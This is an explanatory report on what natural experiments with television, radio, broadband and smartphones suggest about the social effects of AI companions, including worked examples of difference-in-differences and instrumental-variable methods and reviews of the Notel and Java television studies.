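# What natural experiments on new media's arrival predict about the social effects of AI companions

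## New media, AI companions and the problem of forecasting

A new medium rarely reaches everyone at once, and who gets it first is sometimes an accident of geography. In rural Java in the early 2000s, mountains blocked some television signals, so some villages received fewer channels than others in the same district. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) compared more than 600 villages there. For each extra channel a village could receive, people spent about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio, and the typical adult took part in about 4 percent fewer kinds of social activity.

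The comparison is useful because the mountains had nothing to do with how sociable the villagers were. This is a natural experiment, in which something outside the researchers' control determines, almost at random, which people or places get access to a thing. Economists and psychologists have used many natural experiments in the spread of television, radio, broadband and smartphones to measure changes in how people spend their time, whether they join clubs and vote, how many children they have and how they feel.

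AI companions, meaning conversational AI that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, are now spreading, and predictions about them go well beyond the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes research on their psychological effects as early and mixed. Some studies link heavy use to more loneliness and less contact with people, others find that chatbots relieve loneliness, and others find no measurable effect. Hardly any have followed users for long. Research on earlier media can help fill that gap, but only by suggesting hypotheses. For example, television drew Javanese villagers away from their clubs, but whether chatbots draw people away from other activities has to be tested separately.

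### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than those who didn't. Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell from this comparison whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI changes users' social lives, or whether some other circumstance explains both the loneliness and the AI use.

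A survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, an American mental health organisation, had the same problem. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that students who used AI while in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts. This pattern would be expected whether AI made them worse or had no effect, because the comparison selects students who were already in distress. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist not involved in the survey, told the same reporter that preliminary data suggest AI use and mental health influence each other.

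Following the same people over time does not fully separate the effects of AI companions from those of other changes in their lives. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people reported lower well-being. The analysis adjusts for how people felt at the start, which removes some of the confounding, but not the part that comes from events during the year. If a user's best friend moved away, for example, she might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to the chatbot more, without the chatbot having caused any of it. The study also measured time with other people only at the second survey, together with current chatbot use, so it cannot show which changed first.

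Because terrain does not depend on who is lonely, it is a candidate for what statisticians call an instrument, a factor that shifts access to a medium and affects the outcome only through that access. Where a medium arrives in stages, researchers often use difference-in-differences instead, which takes the change over time in places that got the medium and subtracts the change in places that did not.

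### What counts as an AI companion, and how many people have one

Definitions of "AI companion" differ mainly in whether they go by the product or by its use. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) limits the term to conversational AI that offers social companionship, whether as a friend, mentor, relative or lover. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) also defines companions by their relational purpose, but notes that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same software and that people use assistants for companionship and companions for practical tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some users unintentionally form a relationship with a system they opened to get work done. A definition by product would miss those users, who may be numerous. So "AI companion" here covers any conversational AI that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not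 a company sells it for that.

Dedicated companion apps are easy to recognise. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five of them, quotes app-store descriptions that promise a romantic partner, a mentor or a virtual wife. Replika's maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), but that figure does not show how many still use the app. Character.AI, which lets people talk to fictional characters, invented partners or personas of their own making, had around 3.5 million daily visitors in 2024, according to Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reported in October that the company had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, and Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m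 in monthly ad sales*, gives December 17 as the deadline for finding a buyer.

General chatbots reach far more people, but it is harder to count how many use them for companionship. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic and found that relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9 percent of messages. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure alongside 3.2 percent for its own participants' conversations. Surveys give much larger numbers. One of the newest, by the American child-safety organisation Common Sense Media, questioned 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 and is reported in Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

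| Population | What the figure counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | 33% | Gault |
| US students aged 9–17 | Use AI for schoolwork and also for company or in distress | Nearly two-thirds | OPB |
| US children aged 9–12 | Ever used an AI chatbot or companion | Nearly half | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| US teenagers | Regularly use AI for companionship | 52% | *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* |
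| US teenagers | Use generative AI for emotional support | 13% | *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* |
| US adults | Ever used AI for social companionship | 16% | *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* |
| UK adults | Use AI for emotional purposes each week | 8% | *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* |
| Conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot | Emotional support, advice or companionship | 2.9% | *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* |

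Much of the spread comes from how the surveys word their questions. Two surveys of American teenagers give 13 percent and 52 percent, a gap too large to reflect a real difference in how attached the two groups are to chatbots. The Common Sense figure for 9- to 12-year-olds counts even a child who asked a chatbot for help with fractions once. The same survey found that 73 percent of 13-year-olds had used a chatbot, but only 11 percent of the teenagers who used AI enjoyed it "a lot", so heavy attachment is probably much rarer than use.

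The gap between the share of people and the share of messages has a more ordinary explanation. If someone sends a hundred messages a week and two are about a quarrel with her sister, only 2 percent of her messages concern emotional support, but a survey may count her as a person who uses AI for it. Sorting messages by topic also misses people who talk to a chatbot about football for company. Do and colleagues cite audits that place erotic and romantic role-play near the top of ChatGPT's uses, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.9 percent in the representative sample. That sample deserves more weight, though its data end in July 2025. Together, the evidence suggests that companionship is a small part of what people do with AI, but that a large minority of young people have tried it.

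### From access to community

Forecasting a medium's social effects requires an account of how they would come about. The account used throughout this report has five steps: people gain access to the medium; some of them use it; the use displaces another activity, or the users absorb something from the content; the users change; and the community changes with them.

Each step can fail. Access has little effect where nobody wants the technology. People can also use it without giving up anything that matters, and for AI companions displacement may be the step most likely to fail. In the Gallup study, Gault reports, 72 percent of the young people spent their time online scrolling short videos and posts, and six in ten often or always scrolled when they felt lonely. Friendships lose nothing if an hour with a chatbot replaces an hour of scrolling, but if it replaces a phone call to a friend, both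 friends lose something.

Displacement, the loss of one activity because a new one takes its time or does its job, can also be offset by an opposing effect. Zhao and colleagues point out that an AI assistant may finish work faster and so free time for seeing people. It may also answer a question that someone would otherwise have asked a colleague, which removes the small conversation around it. Both can happen to the same person, so reasoning alone can't establish whether people end up with more or less social contact.

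Absorption, by contrast, depends much more on what the medium shows or says than on how many hours it takes. Television viewers can pick up ideas about family life from a drama. A chatbot user might pick up a habit of talking things through, or an expectation that the other party never gets tired or annoyed. In interviews that Do and colleagues cite, companion users described emotional validation and a chance to rehearse social situations. A shy person who rehearses with a companion and then goes to a party may end up socializing more, while a forecaster who considered only hours of use would predict less socializing.

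The last step, from effects on individuals to effects on the community, includes people who never use the medium. If television keeps some members home from a savings group, a neighbour who doesn't own one still meets fewer people there.

### Access effects, user effects and standard deviations

Studies of new media report two numbers, and confusing them can make a large effect look small or reverse its direction. In an invented example, two similar towns have 1,000 adults each. A companion app becomes available in one, and 250 people there start using it. Everyone in both towns fills in a loneliness questionnaire whose scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 10 points. The SD measures how much people's scores vary; on many scales, about two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average. Researchers use it as a common unit for comparing studies with different questionnaires.

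Suppose the 250 users become 2 points less lonely than they would otherwise have been, and nobody else changes. The user effect is the change in those who took up the medium because it became available to them, which here is 2 points, or 0.2 SD. The access effect, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect, is the average change in everyone who could use the medium, including those who didn't. Here it is half a point, or 0.05 SD, because only a quarter of the town used the medium.

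A natural experiment usually yields the access effect directly, by comparing the towns. Researchers then divide that effect by the share of people who took up the medium, so 0.05 divided by 0.25 gives the 0.2 again. Olken makes a similar conversion using minutes instead of people. A 4 percent drop for 14 extra minutes is about 0.3 percent per minute.

Dividing the access effect by the share of users assumes that non-users are unaffected. Suppose the 250 users go out less, which makes each of the other 750 residents 1 point lonelier. Average loneliness in the town rises by a quarter of a point, an access effect of 0.025 SD. Dividing by 0.25 gives a "user effect" of 0.1 SD more loneliness, even though every user became less lonely. For a medium that may change how much people see each other, the access effect is safer to use and often more interesting.

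An effect of 0.1 SD is small. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI assistants lowered loneliness by 0.10 SD among the ChatGPT users they studied, which would be one point on the invented questionnaire.

### How AI companions differ from earlier media

Unlike television and radio, current chatbots can respond to the user personally. Zhang and colleagues note that they remember earlier exchanges and carry a personal conversation from one session to the next. A viewer may grow fond of a soap opera character, but a chatbot can ask the user how a job interview went. Both television and chatbots take up time that people could spend with friends. Because chatbots can also provide part of what a friend provides, they could displace more social contact per hour of use than any broadcast medium on record. They could also displace less, if the conversations send people back to their friends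 in a better mood.

AI companions also give each user different content. Researchers studying a soap opera can watch the recordings and list the ideas viewers were exposed to. Companions have no such shared recording, since one user might be advised to call her mother while another spends the same hour in a romantic role-play. The average effect across users may therefore not match the effect on any of them.

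The value of a telephone or a social network to one person depends on how many other people use it, which economists call a network externality. Harm can also depend on how many people use it. In the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), internet use is associated with higher well-being where few of a person's peers use social media, and with lower well-being where many do. An AI companion works just as well for the only user in town. Nobody has to join because their friends have, and people who quit lose no contacts. This makes social media a less reliable basis for forecasting the effects of AI companions than television, which a person can also enjoy alone.

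The speed of arrival creates a different problem, more for researchers than for users. Outside the capital, Indonesia had a single television station until 1993, and the private channels that followed did not reach every district. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Chatterji and colleagues found that about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. By June 2026 it had become the fastest app to reach a billion monthly users, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). New models now reach most countries at once, so researchers have few places without access to use for comparison, as they could with villages where mountains blocked the television signal.

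Countries still differ in how much they use AI. In the Gallup study, about 20 percent of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used it daily, against almost 40 percent in Brazil. But young Canadians and young Brazilians can open the same apps, and the difference is largely in whether they want to, so comparing them raises the same problem as comparing users with non-users. Companies can also withdraw a companion as abruptly as they introduced it. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed access to an older model, GPT-4o, that some users regarded as a friend. Do and colleagues describe the protests that followed. Users did not control the date, as a good natural experiment requires, but there was no similar place where access had stayed the same to compare them with.

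## How researchers isolate the effect of a medium's arrival

Studies of older media can isolate a medium's effect because some places went without it for a while, and researchers can use those places to estimate what would have happened elsewhere without it. They have mostly found such places by matching towns, following a staggered rollout, using hills that block signals, or using the edges of a network's coverage.

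### Matched towns, before and after

In the simplest design, researchers measure people in a town that is about to get the medium and in one or more similar towns where access isn't changing, then measure them again after the medium arrives. The best-known case is Notel, the pseudonym of a Canadian town that psychologists studied in the 1970s before and after it got television, alongside two towns that already had it.

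The arithmetic is a difference-in-differences:

access effect = (after − before, in places that got the medium) − (after − before, in places that did not)

Subtracting each town's earlier result from its later one removes the effect of permanent differences between towns, such as an unusually friendly population. Subtracting one town's change from another's then removes the effect of changes common to all the towns, such as a hard winter.

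A difference-in-differences comparison isolates the medium's effect only under certain conditions. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the method, sets them out. The main one is parallel trends, which means that without the medium, the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups of towns, even if they started at different levels. The medium must also have no effect before it arrives. This condition would fail if, for example, families let their club memberships lapse the autumn before the transmitter opened. Finally, the outcome in one town must not depend on whether another town has the medium.

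If a study follows a single town and the town's factory closes in the year television arrives, no formula can separate the two effects. Interviewing more residents doesn't help, because they all lived through the closure. Roth and colleagues warn that the usual margins of error assume many places with the medium and many without it, and can be badly wrong when only a few places get it.

### From a raw gap to a user effect

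Suppose ten towns get a television station and ten similar towns don't. All the numbers here are invented.

| Invented figures | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Club meetings per adult per year, towns with the new station | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| Club meetings per adult per year, comparison towns | 24 | 22 | −2 |
| Adults who watch television, towns with the new station | 10% | 70% | +60 points |
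| Adults who watch television, comparison towns | 10% | 20% | +10 points |

The access effect is −5 − (−2) = −3 meetings a year. Comparing attendance only after the station opened would give a gap of 7 meetings a year (15 against 22), but 4 of those 7 were there before it opened.

Dividing by the change in use, itself a difference-in-differences (60 − 10 = 50 points), gives the user effect:

user effect = access effect ÷ change in use = −3 ÷ 0.50 = −6 meetings a year

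This is the instrument ratio, with the arrival of the station as the instrument. Picchetti (2026) works out whose response it measures in *Design-Based Inference for Fuzzy Difference-in-Differences*. In the invented towns, 10 percent of adults were already watching, using tall aerials that picked up a distant signal. Another 10 percent would have put up an aerial during these years anyway, as people did in the comparison towns. Half took up television because the station arrived, and 30 percent still don't watch. The −6 applies only to the half who responded to the station. Those who still don't watch might react quite differently if they started, so the effect on users in a medium's early years is an unreliable guide to its effect on the last adopters.

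The ratio requires that access affect the outcome only through use, a condition called exclusion, and that nobody give up television because the station opened. Picchetti shows that even then, the ratio can include the responses of people who would have started watching anyway, changes over time in how television affects those who already watched, and ordinary diverging trends. All of these drop out on average if a lottery decides which towns get the station, but geography is at best a rough substitute for a lottery.

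Dividing by a small number also magnifies errors. If the station had raised viewing by 2 percentage points instead of 50, an error of half a meeting in the access effect would become an error of 25 meetings in the user effect. Picchetti proposes a test that stays valid in such cases. When access has no statistically significant effect on use, the test gives an infinitely wide range of possible user effects, which is correct because the data can't support an estimate.

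### Stations that open on different dates

Broadcasters rarely start service across a whole country at once. American cities got television in different years, and the economist Matthew Gentzkow used those differences to study its effect on voter turnout. This design compares places that have just got the medium with places that don't have it yet. When the comparison covers hundreds of places, a local event such as a factory closure in one of them has little effect on the result.

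The order in which places get a medium must be unrelated to how the outcome would have changed without it. This may not hold, because companies tend to start with large, rich markets. Higher turnout in rich cities doesn't bias the estimate by itself, but the estimate is biased if turnout was already falling faster in those cities when the first stations opened there.

Olken used a version of this design as a second test of his Javanese results. He compared national surveys from 1990 and 1991, when he could assume that the rural areas he studied received only the state channel, with surveys from 2003. He then checked whether participation had changed more in areas that could by then receive more of the private channels. Because he compared changes, lasting differences in how sociable the areas were could not distort the result.

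### Signals behind hills

The terrain design uses only the part of reception that depends on the mountains between a transmitter and its audience, because companies choose where to put their transmitters but have no control over the terrain.

Over open ground, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance from the transmitter. A ridge in the way weakens it further, although some of the signal bends around the ridge, especially at lower frequencies. Olken entered the location, height and power of Indonesia's television transmitters, along with satellite elevation data, into the Irregular Terrain Model, an engineering program. It predicted the strength of each channel's signal in each subdistrict, the administrative unit above the village. He then calculated the "free-space" signal, the strength each subdistrict would have received with a clear line of sight to the transmitter.

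The study compares subdistricts with the same free-space signal but different predicted signals. If two subdistricts are each 40 kilometres from the same transmitter, and only one has a ridge in between, their free-space signals are identical, so the ridge accounts for the whole difference in reception. Without matching on free-space signal, a strong signal would mostly indicate that a place is close to a city, and people near cities live differently for many reasons. The predictions matched reported reception well. For all 11 channels, the share of village heads who said they could receive the channel rose steeply with predicted strength, along almost the same curve.

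This method assumes that terrain affects social life only through reception, which sounds implausible because mountain villages have worse roads and different work. Olken therefore adjusted for elevation and for distance and travel time to nearby towns, to compare villages in similar positions. He also checked whether reception in Java was related to 24 other village characteristics. It was related to three, and one was a concern because villages with better reception were already less likely to have a social welfare group in 1990, before private television existed. When he dropped the two most extreme of the 155 subdistricts, none of the three relationships was statistically significant, and his main results were similar with or without those two. This is decent evidence for the assumption, though such a check can only cover characteristics that somebody measured.

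This design needs a strong instrument and a precise measure of reception. In the Java villages, the terrain model explained too little of the reception to be usable. Its F-statistic, which measures an instrument's strength, was 2.96, and economists usually want at least 10. Olken therefore applied the model only to the national data, and based the Java results on the reception that households reported, compared within districts. The wording of the reception question also mattered. Households had said whether a channel came in clearly enough to watch, while village heads had said only whether it came in at all. When Olken used the heads' answers for Java instead, he found no significant effect on viewing time or on the number of social organisations.

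### The edges of a network

People just beyond the edge of a cable, telephone or mobile network can make a good comparison group. A cable company wires one street before the next, and broadband over copper telephone lines gets slower as the line from the exchange gets longer, until it stops working. Researchers compare people inside the covered area with people outside it, or use coverage as an instrumental variable for use of the medium. Both methods assume that the company did not draw its boundary around people whose lives were about to change anyway, and that the network brought nothing else that affects the outcome.

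Until February 2011, Apple sold the iPhone in the United States only for use on AT&T's network. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) therefore compared births in counties where AT&T's mobile broadband reached more than 90 percent of residents with births in counties where it reached fewer than 10 percent. Because the comparison is based on coverage rather than iPhone ownership, it estimates the effect of access.

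Myers and Hooper tested whether births also fell faster where Verizon or Sprint had coverage, since neither carrier sold the iPhone in those years. A faster fall there would have suggested that good mobile coverage of any kind went with falling births, but they found no such effect. Researchers call this a placebo test, and it is more persuasive than further statistical adjustment because it could easily have failed.

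### Places that were already drifting apart

All four designs can give misleading estimates if the groups they compare were diverging for other reasons. In the iPhone study, an average of 66 percent of the population was urban in counties with AT&T coverage, compared with 28 percent in counties without it. Between 2007 and 2011, the teen birth rate fell by 12.2 percentage points more in the covered counties. But anything that lowered births faster in cities than in the countryside would have produced the same gap, and those years included a housing crash and a deep recession. When Myers and Hooper reweighted the comparison counties using two different methods, they estimated effects of 4.5 and 8.0 percent, which suggests that factors other than phones probably caused much of the raw gap.

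To defend the comparison, researchers usually plot the two groups over the years before the medium arrived and see whether they moved together. This is worth doing, but Roth and colleagues point out that tests for earlier divergence often miss differences large enough to matter, and that relying only on results that pass the test introduces another bias.

They describe a better approach, which is to ask how much divergence would overturn the result. Suppose the invented towns had drifted apart by at most 1 meeting over a comparable period before the station opened. If the later drift was no larger, the effect of access lies between −4 and −2 meetings. That range still supports the conclusion that television reduced attendance, but allowing for a drift of 3 meetings would extend it to zero.

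### Access that brings more than the medium

Exclusion fails when whatever brings the medium also brings something else. Broadband, for example, lets people work from home and lets shops sell online, so it may change jobs and incomes as well as how people spend their evenings. Comparing towns with and without broadband doesn't isolate the effect of spending evenings online, though it still gives the effect of broadband access, which a government might well want to know.

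Suppose the company in the invented towns built a road to its transmitter, the road let some residents take jobs in the city, and their longer commutes caused 1 of the 3 lost meetings. Television's own access effect is then −2 and its user effect −4, so the earlier estimate of −6 overstated the user effect by half.

Olken faced this problem because places with good television reception also tend to have good radio reception. In Central Java, the correlation between the two signals was between 0.52 and 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. Each channel came with an extra 14 minutes a day of viewing and listening, about half television and half radio. Attributing the whole decline in social activity to television would have doubled the estimated effect per minute, so he reported one effect for the two media together.

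No statistical test can establish exclusion. Researchers can check whether incomes or jobs changed and run placebo tests like the one with Verizon and Sprint, but the argument still depends on knowing how the network came to be where it is.

### Spillovers into comparison places

Researchers use comparison towns to show what life is like without the medium. The comparison may be misleading if people in those towns use the medium anyway or if its use nearby changes their lives.

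Spillovers between towns can make the estimated effect too small or too large. Suppose the invented towns' clubs play each other at football. When some teams in the television towns fold, clubs in the comparison towns lose opponents. If that explains 1 of the 2 meetings lost in the comparison towns, the true background decline was only 1, and the access effect was −4, so the estimate of −3 is too small. But if the keenest members of the failing clubs joined clubs in a nearby comparison town, attendance there would rise and the estimated effect of television would be too large.

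Leakage also affected the iPhone study. People in counties without AT&T coverage could reach much of the same content over Wi-Fi and, from late 2009, on Android phones sold by other carriers. Myers and Hooper conclude that their estimates are probably too low. That follows if leakage was the main flaw, but the estimates may also be biased by trends that already differed between counties with and without coverage.

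Researchers can choose comparison places farther away, where spillovers are weaker, but those places are usually less similar to the ones that received the medium. Some spillover is almost inevitable when a medium changes how much people see each other.

### When arrival dates differ and effects grow

For years, economists analysed staggered arrivals by putting every place and year into one regression that adjusted for each place and each year, a method called two-way fixed effects. It can give badly wrong estimates, even though it looks like a natural extension of comparing two towns.

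Goodman-Bacon (2021) showed in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* that the regression estimate is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups over two periods. His plain-language guide, *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2019), adds that every place serves as a control in some of these comparisons, including places that already have the medium. If the medium's effect is still growing in those places, the regression counts that growth as part of the background trend and subtracts it from the estimated effect elsewhere.

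*Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) gives a small example of how extreme this can get. In a version with two towns, one gets the medium in year 2 and the other in year 3. Nothing else changes, so the table shows the true effect in each year.

| True effect | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early town | 0 | 1 | 4 |
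| Late town | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From year 1 to year 2, the early town rises by 1 and the late town stays the same, which correctly gives an estimated effect of 1. From year 2 to year 3, the late town rises by 1 while the early town, now serving as the comparison, rises by 3, which gives an estimated effect of −2. The regression averages the two and gives −½, even though the medium never had a negative effect and its true average effect over the three town-years with access was 2.

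Media effects may well grow in this way, as people buy television sets, form habits and gradually lose touch with friends. The problem is therefore directly relevant to studies of television and the internet.

The corrected methods now in use avoid treating places that already have the medium as if they didn't. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille compare places that have just gained it with places that lack it both before and after. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018) estimates a separate effect for each group of places that first got access at the same time, then averages the results. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022) uses only observations without the medium to estimate the normal level of the outcome for each place and year, then uses those estimates to predict what places with the medium would have looked like without it.

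In the two-town example, though, a repair can recover only the year 2 effect, which is 1. By year 3 both towns have the medium, so the effect's growth from 1 to 4 can't be measured. A third town still without the medium would make it possible to measure that growth.

The best-known media study to use the old method is a 2011 paper by Gentzkow and colleagues on American newspapers and turnout in presidential elections from 1868 to 1928. It estimated that one more newspaper in a county raised turnout by 0.26 percentage points. According to *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), that figure is a weighted sum of 10,077 separate effects, one for each county and election, and 4,605 of the weights are negative. *Adapting to Misspecification* (2023) gives a repaired estimate nearly twice as large, which strengthens the original conclusion.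 De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille found the difference between the old and repaired estimates statistically significant, but *Adapting to Misspecification* did not at the usual 5 percent level.

The newspaper data seem to be an extreme case. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers. Between 12.0 and 14.9 percent changed sign under a repaired method, but many of these reversals were noise. Hull calculates that the old method gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign only 0.7 to 2.4 percent of the time. The repairs also widened margins of error, by 9 percent on average with methods that predict the missing outcomes and by 40 percent with methods that average clean comparisons.

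This is a good reason to recheck the older media studies, but not to discard them. Some deserve more suspicion than others, because Hull found more reversals where a larger share of places had the treatment from the start. That would be true of a television study whose data begin after the big cities already have stations. Reversals were also rarer in papers published from 2021 on, after economists had learned of the problem, and much of the television research is older.

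### Changes that reach every place at once

Even a perfect version of these designs leaves out any change shared by the places that get the medium and the comparison places. The survey by Roth and colleagues gives a simple model in which the outcome without the medium is a constant for the place, a, plus a constant for the period, p, plus chance variation. If we ignore chance variation and e is the effect of local access, the outcome in a place that gets the medium goes from a + p₁ to a + p₂ + e, a change of p₂ − p₁ + e. The change in a comparison place is p₂ − p₁, so subtracting it leaves only e.

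Now suppose the medium also shifts life everywhere by some amount g, including in places that don't have it yet. Both changes then include g, so subtracting one from the other removes it and still gives e, whatever the size of g.

In the invented example, the calculation treated the comparison towns' loss of 2 meetings a year as background, but television could plausibly have caused that loss too. A national association might have closed its local branches everywhere because members in the television towns had stopped paying, or magazines might have spread a fashion for staying in. The total effect in the television towns would then be −5 meetings a year, but the design would still give −3.

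Myers and Hooper cite a study by Hudson and Moscoso Boedo that found a break in teen fertility around 2007 across 128 countries. A worldwide break would be consistent with smartphones changing how a whole generation socialised, but also with the effects of the financial crisis or anything else that spread around the world in those years. Comparing American counties removes the worldwide change, whatever caused it, and measures only the additional change where coverage was better. When researchers scale up such estimates to a national total, they in effect assume that the medium caused none of the worldwide change.

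The designs also can't measure effects that take longer than the rollout to appear, because once the last places get the medium, there are none without it left for comparison. For the iPhone on AT&T's network, the comparison period was less than four years.

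## Time use: what people do less of

Someone who starts spending two hours a day on a new medium has to spend two hours less on other things, unless she can do some of them at the same time, such as ironing in front of the television. The number of hours doesn't show which activities she gives up, and this matters because losing an hour of homework has very different consequences from losing an hour of staring out of the window.

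In *Television and the Child*, Himmelweit, Oppenheim and Vince (1958) called these losses displacement effects and distinguished them from the effects of what children saw on the screen. Among English schoolchildren, mostly aged 10 to 14, they found that the two kinds of effect could oppose each other. Many children read fewer books because viewing took up the time, but they also read some books because television had dramatised them.

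Early in the project a transmitter opened in Norwich, where few people had been able to watch television before. Himmelweit and her colleagues tested nearly all the city's children in two age groups, waited for families to buy sets, and almost a year later compared the children who now had one with those who didn't. Families still chose whether to buy a set, but testing the children beforehand made the study better than most comparisons of buyers with non-buyers.

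### Which activities should lose

Researchers have since used two principles to predict which activities a medium displaces, and *Changes in early adolescents' time use after acquiring their first mobile phone* (Röhlke, 2024) describes both. One is functional similarity, which dates from the television research of the 1950s and holds that a new medium replaces whatever did the same job less well. On this account, television replaced radio as evening entertainment. *Telecommunications in Transcultural Perspective* (Steinbring and Granzberg, 1980) includes a similar case from northern Manitoba, where Algonkian communities showed films less often once people had television.

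The other principle concerns what Röhlke calls marginal fringe activities, which are loosely organised and easy to give up. A child who wants to watch a programme can skip half an hour of reading without anyone noticing, but if she skips football practice, the coach will ask where she was.

The two principles often make the same prediction, but not about dropping in on neighbours. A visit serves a different purpose from watching a drama, so functional similarity gives no reason to expect fewer visits, while the fringe principle does. Functional similarity also becomes vague when a medium serves many purposes, as a phone does, because almost any activity that declines can be called similar afterwards. It makes a real prediction only if the researcher specifies the purpose beforehand.

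### Television and going out

The fullest before-and-after study of television's arrival is a Canadian study of a town without television, which the researchers called Notel, and two comparison towns, which they called Unitel and Multitel. Tannis MacBeth Williams, the psychologist who directed it, published a book on the study in 1986, after describing the main results in Steinbring and Granzberg's volume. In the summer of 1973, a colleague told her that Notel was about to get television, and her team had just enough time to measure people before it arrived. They returned two years later.

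Williams and Gordon Handford listed the public places and activities in each town, such as curling competitions, rug-weaving bees and the police station. They asked residents which of these they had taken part in over the past year, and counted each person's "entries". The table gives each town's median viewing, and average entries for the 481 people who answered both times.

| Town | Channels before | Channels after | Weekly hours of viewing | Entries per person | Change in entries |
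|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notel | None | One Canadian | 0 → 25 | 65.3 → 50.2 | −15.1 |
| Unitel | One Canadian | Two Canadian | 21 → 25 | 50.1 → 46.6 | −3.5 |
| Multitel | One Canadian, three American | The same | 23 → 25 | 44.7 → 41.2 | −3.5 |

Notel lost 11.6 more entries than the other towns (the difference-in-differences), about 18 percent of its starting level. Notel had as many activities on offer after television as before (279 against 271), so people were taking part less in activities that were still available. Participation fell most in sports. Before television, Notel residents over 55 took part in more activities than their peers in the other towns, but two years later participation in Notel dropped off with age as it did elsewhere.

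The team also tested children and found that, after television arrived, second-grade boys and third-graders of both sexes in Notel read less well than children in those grades had two years earlier. Children who had already learned to read didn't get worse at it. Notel's fourth- and seventh-graders lost their earlier advantage over children in the other towns at thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects such as a newspaper. Their vocabulary and spatial ability didn't change. The spatial result is reassuring, because the researchers had included that test when they could think of no reason why television would affect it.

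Displacement could explain the results on reading and unusual uses. The person who tested the children thought that many of their answers about unusual uses came from things they had tried in play, and that Notel's children had played more. Displacement is a less natural explanation for two other changes, which the children could have picked up from the programmes. Notel's children became more aggressive in the playground, physically and verbally, and their views of how boys and girls should behave became more traditional.

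These findings rest on one town that got television, and the road between Notel and Unitel improved at about the same time. Williams didn't think the road mattered much, because residents used a different one to reach the nearest larger community. A recession also reduced visits to businesses in all three towns, slightly more in Notel. If the first survey happened to catch Notel in an unusually busy year, entries would have fallen anyway. Williams advised caution about causal claims.

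Still, the pattern is roughly what a real effect would produce. Participation in Notel moved towards the level in the two towns that had had television for ten years or more, but hadn't reached it after two years. The study should count as good evidence that television can reduce participation, but weak evidence of how much. People have relied on it for more than that. Olken points out that when the political scientist Robert Putnam blamed television in 2000 for part of the decline of American community life, this was the only study he used to establish cause. Olken's later study of Javanese villages provided much broader evidence for the argument.

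The Notel figures also show how little of the time spent watching television came from organised activities. A person who watched 25 hours a week watched 1,300 hours a year. Even if each of the 11.6 lost entries had taken ten hours a year, together they would account for only 116 of those hours, less than a tenth. The rest came from time at home or from activities that nobody listed.

Time diaries can show where such hours come from. In the mid-1960s the Hungarian researcher Alexander Szalai organised a project in which people in 12 countries wrote down everything they did in a day. The American sociologist John Robinson compared the diaries of people who owned a television with those of people who didn't. Owners spent less time on radio, cinema and books, as functional similarity predicts. They also slept less and socialised less outside the home, which seems to fit the fringe principle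 better, since television doesn't serve the same function as sleep.

Owners and non-owners differed in other ways, since people with television sets in 1965 were often richer. But the findings on what owners did less of match Notel's on going out, the one activity where they overlap, and the two studies have different flaws.

### The internet's early harms, and how they faded

Television only delivers programmes, so it was easy to believe that it made people socialise less. The internet carries messages between people, so few expected the first careful study of its use in American homes to find the same effect.

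*Internet paradox* (Kraut and colleagues, 1998) followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households through their first one to two years online. They used the internet heavily to communicate, but those who used it more came to talk less with their families at home, kept up with fewer people, and grew lonelier and more depressed.

Teenagers seemed to suffer most. According to Gross, Juvonen and Gable (2002), Kraut's team suspected that teenagers were giving up close ties with nearby friends and family for weak ties with strangers online. If so, online conversation was replacing a functionally similar but better kind because it was easier to get.

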